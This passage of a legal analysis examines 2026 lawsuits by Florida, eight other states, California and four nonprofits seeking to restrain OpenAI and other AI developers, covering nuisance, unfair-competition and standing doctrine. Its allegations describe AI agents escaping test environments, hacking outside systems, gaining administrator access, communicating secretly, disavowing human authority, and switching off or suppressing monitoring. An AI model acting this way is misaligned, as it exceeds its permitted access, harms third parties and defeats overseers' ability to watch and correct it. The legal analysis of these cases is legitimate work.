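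OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that the count about children's data raised a new question of federal law, and that only federal courts can hear a state's suit to enforce the privacy statute. Florida's complaint had disclaimed any federal claim. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state asked on 10 July for the case to go back to Highlands County and for OpenAI to pay the state's legal fees.

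Judge Cannon returned the case to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that she held that she had no jurisdiction over a state consumer claim based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption didn't apply. Complete preemption applies in the rare cases where Congress has displaced state law so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one. Her ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law blocks the claim. Altman has also reserved the defence that Florida's courts have no power over him personally.

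The ruling helped Florida seek an early injunction. A federal judge might have required the state to prove that irreparable harm was likely, while Florida's courts presume such harm when the state enforces its police power. Uthmeier filed his motion less than three weeks after the case returned to state court.

### The motion of 28 September

As WPTV reports, Florida wants a temporary injunction that would make OpenAI stop:

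- developing new models without safety guardrails and approval from an independent third party
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and robust age checks
- marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate
- letting ChatGPT claim human feelings or consciousness, or use first-person language
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

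Uthmeier took much of his evidence from OpenAI. He quoted Altman's speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, in which Altman agreed that companies shouldn't train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's motion described the injunction as one the defendants had "publicly endorsed".

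That goes too far. Altman has called for limits on the whole industry, and a company can reasonably want such limits but refuse one that binds it alone, because its rivals would carry on. But Altman also set a standard for training, which is useful to Florida because a judge could ask OpenAI to present its "extremely strong case" for the next model. If OpenAI couldn't, it would struggle to explain why outside approval was unreasonable.

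Uthmeier also wrote that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works", according to WLRN. This is weaker evidence, because it's possible to predict what a product will do without knowing how it works. People took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, and by then they had long experience of its effects. Florida needs to show that OpenAI can't predict what its models will do.

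The request to stop new models also goes beyond the complaint. An early injunction normally protects something the plaintiff could win at the end of the case. In De Beers v. United States (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a preliminary injunction that froze a company's assets, because the government's antitrust suit was not about those assets. The decision doesn't bind a Florida judge applying Florida law, but OpenAI could use its reasoning. The state could answer that its complaint already accuses OpenAI of offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing", or, more simply, it could amend the complaint.

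The wording of Florida's consumer statute is a greater obstacle. The statute covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. Training a model in a California laboratory is none of these. The state might be able to stop OpenAI from offering an untested model to Floridians, since the statute allows an injunction against a likely future violation. An order against building the model would need a different legal basis, most likely public nuisance.

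OpenAI responded publicly to the motion by pointing to the training pause it had announced three days earlier. It also offered to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The company has denied responsibility for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the suspect allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand, and called the chatbot a general-purpose tool. As of 12 November, the motion was still pending and no hearing had been reported.

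### The eight states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Seven are Republicans and one is a Democrat. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance by exposing residents to health risks, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some also rely on newer statutes. Nebraska, for example, cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

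The Iowa and Idaho suits allege facts similar to those in Florida's. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, coached people on suicide and made minors addicted. Idaho alleges that false assurances about safety led people to trust the chatbot more, which brought OpenAI more users, data and subscription revenue. This is a conventional deception claim, which the state can support with ordinary evidence such as advertisements and chat logs.

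Some of the states also describe much larger dangers. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Kansas's allegation that OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, developed secret ways to communicate, and wrote themselves instructions declaring that they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". One of the eight complaints lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the irreparable harms that the public has suffered. It may count a threat as a harm already suffered because a plaintiff usually has to show irreparable harm to get an injunction.

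The states want judges to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, especially for young users, and to award penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless the models are aligned with human values. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI would have to show this alignment, while Geo News reports that it would have to ensure it. The difference matters because a company can show a judge test results, but nobody can yet guarantee how a self-improving model will behave.

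OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, the Associated Press reports. By mid-November no court had decided whether the allegations were true. Because each state sued separately, OpenAI has to defend eight cases before eight judges. If one of those judges were willing to issue an order that reaches outside the state, a loss in that case could disrupt OpenAI's work everywhere.

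### California

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The first page of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows authorised public officials to abate a public nuisance.

The state's main factual claim is that OpenAI's assurances didn't match its practice. According to California Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. He alleges that the company deliberately removed from those models the safeguards it puts on released ones, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

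He lists intrusions besides the one at Hugging Face. Agents allegedly attacked databases of code that many applications depend on, reached health information held by a foreign government, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI knew about the June incident at the time, it would struggle to claim that it had no warning of the July attack.

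California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The gap would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had suggested that there were only 27, or if the undisclosed incidents included serious ones. The gap alone doesn't prove deception, because a company may have good reasons to publish only the serious cases.

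When Bonta's office served a subpoena in October, OpenAI promised to provide information about the incident and its response. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A California judge may draw an inference against a party that wilfully suppresses evidence, but redacting a document on legal grounds isn't suppression. The lawsuit gives the state a more direct remedy, since each side can now demand documents and sworn testimony from the other and ask the judge to enforce those demands.

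The state wants abatement, injunctions, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counts once against each of the two named defendants, the total is at most $400,000. If each copy of a misleading statement counts, the total could be far larger. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million based on a count of deceptive marketing materials for surgical mesh.

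SB 53 isn't among the laws cited on the complaint's first page, but California may still rely on it, because a plaintiff can use a breach of SB 53 to show an unlawful practice under the UCL without citing the act on that page. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit SB 53's duty to comply with a published safety plan if those policies were part of the plan. But Bonta doesn't need SB 53 for either claim, and relying on it would let OpenAI argue that the act's penalties are the only remedy for a breach.

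News reports of the filing mention no motion for a preliminary injunction. Unless California files one, OpenAI will not have to change anything until there is a judgment or a settlement.

### How a public nuisance claim works

In California a plaintiff has to establish four things:

1. The defendant's conduct interferes with a right that the public shares.
2. The interference is substantial and unreasonable.
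3. The defendant caused it or helped to cause it.
4. There is still something to abate.

A break-in at one company's servers normally violates only that company's rights, so California has to explain why a public right is at stake. It can point to the number of people affected, since the Civil Code requires harm to a community or a considerable number of people. An attack on a database of shared code can affect everyone who runs software built from that code. The state also argues that any computer on the internet could be attacked next.

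An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The California Supreme Court used this test in People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna (1997), when it upheld a preliminary injunction against members of a street gang in San Jose. The result in OpenAI's case may depend on how the judge describes the conduct. California weighs the harm against the value of unsafe testing, which is close to nothing, while OpenAI would weigh it against the value of testing as a whole. That value is considerable, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking skills can't know which safeguards it needs.

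A fairer comparison is between the harm and the burden of testing more safely. Suppose a better-isolated environment would have cost OpenAI $20 million and delayed its tests by two weeks. The judge would ask whether the attacks this environment would have prevented were worse than the expense and delay.

OpenAI's executives have argued that AI is safer when many people have it, and have compared AI safeguards to better roads and seat-belt laws, the Los Angeles Times reports. That argument defends the release of finished products but does little to justify a test in which the company has removed the safeguards. The seat-belt comparison also supports legal requirements, since the law requires drivers to wear seat belts.

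Causation is the strongest part of California's case because OpenAI's own agents carried out the intrusions, on OpenAI's computers and during OpenAI's tests. In most of the other nine cases, the injury also depended on what a user did. If a man asks ChatGPT about guns and then shoots and kills someone, OpenAI will argue that he caused the death.

A court can abate a nuisance only if the dangerous condition still exists or is likely to return. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments since July. California therefore has to show that the new environments are inadequate too, or that OpenAI can't be trusted to keep using them. It can cite an early October report in which, according to the state, OpenAI said agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

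### Lead paint and opioids

Two rulings about dangerous products show how far courts disagree over public nuisance. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a suit by ten California cities and counties, the California Court of Appeal upheld a finding of nuisance against companies that had sold lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The companies argued that paint inside a home was a private matter, but the judges treated housing as a resource the community depends on, like water or electricity. They held the companies responsible for promoting the paint for indoor use while knowing it could poison children, not simply for making and selling it.

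The judges also approved an unusual form of abatement, in which the companies had to pay into a fund for finding and removing lead hazards in other people's homes. The trial judge had set the fund at $1.15 billion, but the appeal court limited it to houses built before 1951, because there wasn't enough evidence that the companies had promoted indoor lead paint after that. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the suit began.

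Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in State v. Johnson & Johnson (2021). A trial judge had found that the company marketed opioids misleadingly and had ordered it to pay $465 million towards ending the state's opioid crisis. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to one, refusing to extend nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of a lawful product. It reasoned mainly that a dangerous product harms individuals and seldom interferes with a shared resource such as air or water, that a manufacturer can't control its product after selling it, and that nuisance law could make a company liable forever for products it sold long ago.

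The lead-paint ruling binds trial judges in San Francisco, unless another California appeal court disagrees with it. Bonta can also make a good case under Oklahoma's reasoning, because OpenAI hadn't sold the experimental models to anyone and was supposed to be controlling them when they attacked other computers. His claim is closer to a traditional nuisance case over factory smoke drifting across a town than to a case over pills. Under Oklahoma's reasoning, he would have more trouble showing that the attacks violated a public right, because a judge might see them as a series of private break-ins.

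The user-harm claims fit Oklahoma's reasoning less well, because a harmful conversation injures one person at a time. They still fit better than the opioid claims did, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can quickly change how it responds in every conversation, while Johnson & Johnson couldn't recall a pill that a patient had swallowed. A recent case in New Mexico suggests that some courts will accept such claims anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026 the state won a $567 million nuisance abatement order against Meta, on top of $375 million in penalties that a jury had imposed for 75,000 violations.

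Florida has two further problems. One of the statutes it cites, section 60.05, lets the Attorney General sue over nuisances that another section defines largely in terms of buildings and other places. OpenAI will argue that a chatbot isn't a place, and the state may have to rely on the common law instead. The state would then have to deal with Penelas v. Arms Technology (2001), in which Miami-Dade County asked for an order making gun manufacturers redesign their products. A Florida appeal court refused because it saw the request as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. Trial judges elsewhere in Florida generally have to follow such a ruling unless their own appeal court has decided otherwise. This may be the most dangerous precedent for Florida's motion, because an order that makes every new OpenAI model wait for outside approval looks a lot like regulation.

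Courts can also use nuisance law to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), an Illinois village sued over a toxic chemical landfill above an abandoned coal mine. No leak had hurt anyone, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it was highly probable that the chemicals would escape. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought that requiring a high probability of harm was too strict. He wrote that a court should sometimes act to prevent a devastating harm even when that harm is uncertain.

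Ryan's view would help the states against OpenAI, but he was writing only for himself, and the evidence in Wilsonville was unusually concrete. The chemicals were already in the ground and the mine was already collapsing in places. There is no comparable physical evidence about a model that OpenAI hasn't trained. The agents it has already lost control of are closer to the facts in Wilsonville, and California based its case on them.

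### The "unfair" part of California's claim

California courts have used three tests for whether a practice is unfair under the UCL, and the state's Supreme Court hasn't chosen between them for suits like Bonta's:

- The balancing test compares the harm to victims with the practice's usefulness. It is almost the same as the nuisance test, so California would probably win or lose both together.
- Under the tethering test, the practice must offend a policy that lawmakers have already expressed in a specific law. The state could point to laws against hacking, or to SB 53's requirement that developers plan for models that get around oversight.
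- A third test borrows the FTC Act's definition of an unfair practice, which covers only substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid.

Hugging Face couldn't have avoided an attack that it had no reason to expect, but the federal test is still awkward for California because the company wasn't acting as OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Bonta's best answer is in the summary of his office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the burden of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

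The tethering test gives OpenAI more protection, because it stops a judge from inventing a new duty and punishing a company for breaking it. But lawmakers have already addressed hacking. Intent is the harder question, because California's main computer-crime statute applies to people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and OpenAI will say it didn't know what its agents were doing. A judge could accept this as a defence to the crime and still find that the company acted unfairly by running a test it couldn't watch.

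A judge alone will decide these questions, because the California Supreme Court held in Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court (2020) that neither side has a right to a jury when the government sues under the UCL, even if the state seeks penalties. Florida has demanded a jury for its case. Teenagers' deaths would probably influence a jury more than an argument about test environments would influence a judge.

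### From past harm to future models

An injunction should prevent the kind of wrong that the plaintiff has proved. The three sets of cases differ most on this point.

| | Harm already alleged | Future danger that the order addresses | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Suicides, violence, addiction and the collection of children's data | New models built without independent guardrails and approval | OpenAI's alleged habit of rushing safety tests |
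| Eight states | Similar harm to users, with some allegations about rogue agents | Models that improve themselves | OpenAI's alleged loss of control over its agents |
| California | Intrusions by agents during testing | More intrusions of the same kind | The same company, the same activity and similar models |

If a Florida judge accepted everything the state alleges about children, the judge could order age checks, parental consent and an end to certain features, because each would stop something the state had proved. A ban on training would also cover models that children never use, such as one that designs medicines. The allegation about GPT-4o's one-week evaluation is the strongest link between the harm to children and a ban on training, since a company that rushed one model could rush the next. That allegation supports an order for proper testing before a release in Florida, but it would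 support a ban on training only if training itself were dangerous, which the harm to ChatGPT's users doesn't show.

The eight states face a wider gap between the harms they allege and the risk from self-improving AI. A model might improve itself inside a data centre without ever giving anyone medical advice. Kansas's allegations about rogue agents are more relevant than the allegations all eight states make about teenagers, because a developer that can't control today's agents is harder to trust with systems that change themselves. The states would still have to prove that link with evidence about self-improvement, however many cases of harm to individuals they present.

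California has the easiest link to prove. If agents escaped from tests more than 80 times, a judge can reasonably expect more escapes unless the tests change, and an order about how OpenAI runs its tests would address that directly. Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but he can win an order for safer testing without proving them right. That may be why his case is the most likely of the three to produce such an order. It also means the case gives a judge little basis for stopping OpenAI from building more capable models.

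California also has financial reasons not to ask for a halt. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### OpenAI's replies

While OpenAI's pause lasts, it weakens Florida's argument for an emergency order, but it does nothing for people who already use ChatGPT. It also leaves OpenAI to decide when its safeguards are good enough, while Florida wants somebody independent to decide. If OpenAI really intends to wait for adequate safeguards, an outside check might add little delay. The company could fairly answer that nobody has said who would do the checking or what standard they would apply.

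A pause in training also doesn't stop agents that OpenAI has already trained. In the October report, the agents that turned off monitoring were in use inside the company. Bonta can therefore argue that the danger continues whether or not OpenAI has resumed training.

OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is a weak legal defence. In Moog Industries v. FTC (1958), a company wanted to postpone an order against it until the Federal Trade Commission had dealt with competitors doing the same thing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could decide whether to postpone the order, unless the agency clearly abused its discretion. State attorneys general have similar freedom to pick their cases, and Bonta has an obvious reason to pick the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

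It also does not help OpenAI much that every major laboratory has the same problem. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for losing barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Calling the problem common also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the July attack was unforeseeable.

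The objection is stronger when a judge chooses a remedy. If only OpenAI has to stop training, its customers and researchers can move to a rival with the same weaknesses, and the public may be no safer. An order for safer testing would drive fewer of them away, because OpenAI could keep competing while it complied. The other laboratories would also know what a court might require of them next.

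## Private suits to stop AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco judge to stop them from building more capable systems. Other private plaintiffs had asked courts to freeze or restrict AI products since 2023, without success. Unlike an attorney general, a private group has to prove that it has already lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

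### What the nonprofits allege

The suit relies on a single statute, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog report on the complaint, the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems
- developing superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks)
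- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute forbids the first two by name. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits argue the companies have violated state policy on the safe development of frontier AI, on public nuisance and on unauthorised access to computers. Nuisance law and computer-access law contain prohibitions, so a breach of either can count as unlawful under the UCL. The frontier-AI policy presumably comes from SB 53, which doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

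Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs open their complaint with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents. According to news stories they cite, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database, while Anthropic's agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The nonprofits will need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX, because a judge won't restrain one company for what a rival's agents did.

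California's computer-crime statute lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages and an injunction, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under it. None of these incidents affected the nonprofits' own computers, so the nonprofits have to sue under the UCL instead.

They also cite a California law that bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agents did, and the law doesn't help prove a harm that hasn't happened yet.

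The incidents involve existing models, but the suit is about future ones, so the nonprofits must show that the danger grows with capability. According to the Associated Press's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That finding supports some limit on capability, but it doesn't show that the limit should be set at today's level.

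### The executives' warnings

The nonprofits quote the leaders of four of the companies and a research paper from the fifth, Google, and the quotations vary a lot in value as evidence. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Both men spoke before OpenAI or Musk's AI company existed. A court can generally treat a leader's statement as the company's own only if the company had authorised him to speak for it, which neither company could have done before it existed. The statements could still show that the two men knew of the danger.

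Altman's statement that AI will probably lead to the end of the world is his best known and the easiest to dismiss. The plaintiff in an earlier Hawaii suit quoted it in Scientific American and conceded that Altman was probably joking.

A 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers is much better evidence, because they work for the defendant and chose their words carefully. The paper says that AI matching human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Zuckerberg's statement is the weakest evidence, since he acknowledged only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including how to keep it under human control.

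Even a company that clearly admits its product is dangerous hasn't admitted to breaking the law. Companies legally sell motorcycles, chainsaws and cigarettes. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the complaint for the nonprofits, was therefore wrong to say, in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release "products they know are unsafe in any respect". His argument that a danger to the whole public can be a nuisance is stronger, because people can choose not to ride a motorcycle but can't opt out of a pandemic.

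### The order they want

Athrappully reports that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The injunction would also bar work on AI designed to keep improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader.

The order would limit each company to the level of its own best model, which would freeze the companies in their present ranking. The fifth-place company couldn't build a model as good as one the leader already sells. It could fairly object that a product the public already uses doesn't become intolerable when a second company makes it. A single ceiling for all five would meet that objection, but companies below it could then keep training.

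To get an immediate order, the nonprofits would have to move for a preliminary injunction as well as file a complaint. They wouldn't have the presumption of public harm that helps governments in California, and they would probably have to post security for the companies' losses.

A different lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, Bot Mutiny notes, citing CBS News. Three of the nonprofits' defendants and Musk's AI business therefore face one suit for going too fast and another for conspiring to slow down. Competition law restricts private agreements between rivals to hold back output, but obeying a court order is not such an agreement, so the two claims conflict less than they appear to. A developer that wants everyone to slow down might benefit from losing to the nonprofits.

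By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

### Why a federal court would probably dismiss the suit

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue over an AI disaster before it happens. The first obstacle in federal court is standing. The U.S. Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent.

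In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications. They feared that the government would intercept their own calls with contacts abroad, and some had paid to travel and talk in person instead. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing to sue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of five guesses about what the government and a surveillance court would do. The travel costs didn't give them standing either, because plaintiffs can't create it by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending.

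A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe depends on a similar chain of events. The developer must train a stronger model, lose control of it and fail to contain it, and the model must then do something that injures this plaintiff. A chain of five events, each as likely as not, has about a 3 percent chance of being completed. But Alito accepted in a footnote that a "substantial risk" has sometimes been enough, and plaintiffs would rely on that phrase.

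The Supreme Court held in FEC v. Akins (1998) that a plaintiff can have standing to sue over a widely shared injury if it is concrete. Death in an AI catastrophe is plainly concrete, even if everyone else would die too, but the plaintiff would have difficulty showing that it is imminent.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) concerned what counts as a "concrete" injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could get damages for the false flags. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the other files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. A dangerous model that has never left the laboratory resembles that letter. But Kavanaugh also wrote that a person can seek an injunction against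 a risk of future harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial, so a plaintiff who seeks only an injunction has a better chance than one who seeks damages.

Since FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), nonprofits have had more trouble using their own spending as grounds to sue. In that case, medical groups opposed to abortion had spent money on studies and public campaigns against a drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the groups had no standing, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant.

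### Standing under the UCL

The nonprofits sued in a state court, where the constitutional limits on federal judges don't apply. But since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, section 17204 of the UCL has let a private party sue only if it has suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition. The loss can be small, but a group can't rely on its members' losses.

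Staff time can count. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they referred patients to outside providers. The association, which represents doctors, said that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising members and opposing the policy. Aetna argued that this was ordinary advocacy and not a loss. The California Supreme Court disagreed and let the case continue. It held that an organisation has standing if:

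1. it had a genuine mission before the dispute
2. the practice threatened that mission
3. it spent money or staff time in response
4. the spending was separate from the lawsuit and preparations for it.

Suppose a child-safety group planned to spend the autumn working on social media issues, but one of its analysts instead spends 200 hours writing guidance for schools on rogue AI agents. At $50 an hour, the group has lost $10,000 and probably has standing to sue. The loss would not count toward standing if the analyst spent those hours collecting executives' quotations for a complaint.

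The companies will say that the 2023 ruling is out of date. It relied on older federal decisions about organisations' spending, which the U.S. Supreme Court read narrowly a year later in the abortion-drug case. Voters also declared in Proposition 64 that they meant to stop suits by people with no injury under the federal Constitution's standing rules. This argument is serious, but it is for the California Supreme Court to decide. That court was interpreting a state statute in 2023, and a San Francisco trial judge has to follow its interpretation unless it overrules the decision.

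### Whether the nonprofits have lost anything

The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That claim has to hold for each company separately, since a group that spent all its time on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face hasn't lost anything because of Meta.

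Of the four groups, the Alliance for Secure AI has the mission closest to the subject of the suit, but the companies can ask what it diverted its staff from, since AI risk is its normal work. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so a move to catastrophic risk is easier to recognise as a diversion, but it has more trouble connecting its loss to the order. Its chief executive, Brooke Istook, mentioned chatbots that push children towards suicide and AI tools that turn their photos into abuse material. Existing products do both, and a freeze would leave them on the market. Istook also argued that the protections her group has spent years fighting for won't be enough if companies can't control their systems. That argument fits the order better but depends on a forecast.

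Public Citizen is a general consumer group with a mission broad enough to cover almost any danger to the public. If that were enough, it could gain the right to challenge any business practice with a few days' work. The Aetna ruling limits this only by requiring a real threat and a real response, which a well-funded group can usually show.

The nature of the threat is the biggest difference from the Aetna case. Aetna had already adopted its policy, and the doctors' association was responding to the policy's effects on the association's members. The nonprofits can make a similar argument about agents that have already broken into computers. But nobody has built superintelligence, so their spending on that threat looks more like the travel costs in Clapper. They could answer that the companies are trying to build it now, and that the attempt is the practice they object to.

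The claim will probably survive an early motion to dismiss, when the judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true. Timesheets and budgets will matter later. The case needs only one plaintiff with standing. The California Supreme Court confirmed in McGill v. Citibank (2017) that a private plaintiff with standing can seek an order protecting the whole public without bringing a class action.

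### The earlier suits

The class action of June 2023 combined privacy claims with a request for a freeze. Its plaintiffs, who identified themselves only by initials, dropped it that September, before any judge had considered the freeze. A similar suit filed in February 2024 didn't produce a freeze either.

In May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed Cousart v. OpenAI, a near copy of the 2023 complaint, but let the plaintiffs try again. The complaint was so long and so full of policy grievances that he could hardly tell whether they had a legal claim. The nonprofits' lawyers seem to have learned from this. They rely on one statute, ask for no damages and leave out privacy.

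The Hawaii plaintiff sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025 and asked for a temporary restraining order. The order would have kept ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of Hawaii until the company showed that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. This request was more modest than a freeze because it covered one state and OpenAI could have ended the order by meeting its own standard. But restraining orders are for emergencies, and ChatGPT had already been available for more than two years. OpenAI kept offering ChatGPT in Hawaii.

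### The political-question defence

In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that the suit raised a political question. Federal courts refuse to decide a question if the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the President, or if judges have no legal standard for answering it. The U.S. Supreme Court listed the signs of a political question in Baker v. Carr (1962), but held that the dispute in that case, over unequal voting districts, wasn't one.

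The closest parallel is a climate suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to erosion, which sued oil and power companies for the cost of moving. In 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed the nuisance claim partly as a political question, because she would have had to decide what level of emissions was acceptable and who should pay for climate change. The appeals court affirmed on another ground. A judge who capped AI at its present level would likewise have to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit. According to Athrappully, Zuckerberg argued in August that treating AI as too dangerous to share would concentrate power. No statute specifies how to weigh that concern against the risk of a pandemic.

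The defence is much weaker against a hacking claim. Judges routinely decide whether someone accessed a computer without permission, and that question doesn't become political because an AI agent did it or because AI is a prominent subject in Congress or the White House. The AI accord that Trump and the companies signed in September is voluntary, so it doesn't displace anyone's legal duties.

In San Francisco, the companies are more likely to rely on a related California rule that lets a judge decline to hear a UCL claim if it would require the court to decide complex policy or do a regulator's job. In Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital (2007), a plaintiff claimed that nursing homes employed too few nurses. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal because a state agency was better placed to decide how many nurses each home needed. But California has no agency that licenses frontier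 models, so a judge who declined the nonprofits' case would be leaving it to lawmakers. That makes declining harder to justify for a claim about past intrusions than for a request to limit capability in general.

### Whether the UCL gets round the lawmakers' choice

California courts let private parties sue under a statute only if lawmakers clearly intended it. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can recover penalties, and whistleblowers are the only private parties the law allows to sue. New York's amended RAISE Act expressly rules out private suits. Leaving enforcement to one official spares developers from conflicting suits over a new law, but the public then depends on that official's willingness to act.

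New York's general consumer law probably doesn't offer a way around this. In Schlessinger v. Valspar (2013), customers sued under that law over a breach of another statute, which gave them no right to sue. New York's highest court rejected the claim because breaching the other statute wasn't in itself a deceptive act.

California law is more permissive, because a UCL plaintiff can often base its claim on a law that it couldn't enforce directly. It can't, however, use the UCL to avoid a rule that bars its claim. The California Supreme Court applied both principles in Zhang v. Superior Court (2013). Private parties can't sue insurers under the state's insurance code for mishandling claims, and they can't avoid that rule by relabeling the suit as unfair competition. But Zhang could sue her insurer under the UCL for false advertising, because that was a separate wrong, even though the facts overlapped.

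The nonprofits' nuisance and hacking claims allege separate wrongs in the same sense. They don't depend on SB 53, so the fact that it doesn't mention private suits shouldn't block them. The frontier-AI claim is easier to challenge, because a judge could see it as private groups trying to enforce an act that lawmakers left to the Attorney General, and to get more under it than he could.

The companies may also argue that SB 53 permits them to train frontier models, since it regulates that training without forbidding it. Under the Cel-Tech decision, a court can't use the UCL to punish conduct that lawmakers have clearly permitted. The companies' argument probably fails, because the California Supreme Court distinguished between permitting something and merely not banning it, and SB 53 doesn't grant anyone a right to train a model. But SB 53 is still poor support for a ban. Neither it nor the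 vetoed SB 1047 capped how capable a model could be, so the nonprofits want a judge to impose a limit that California's legislature has never passed.

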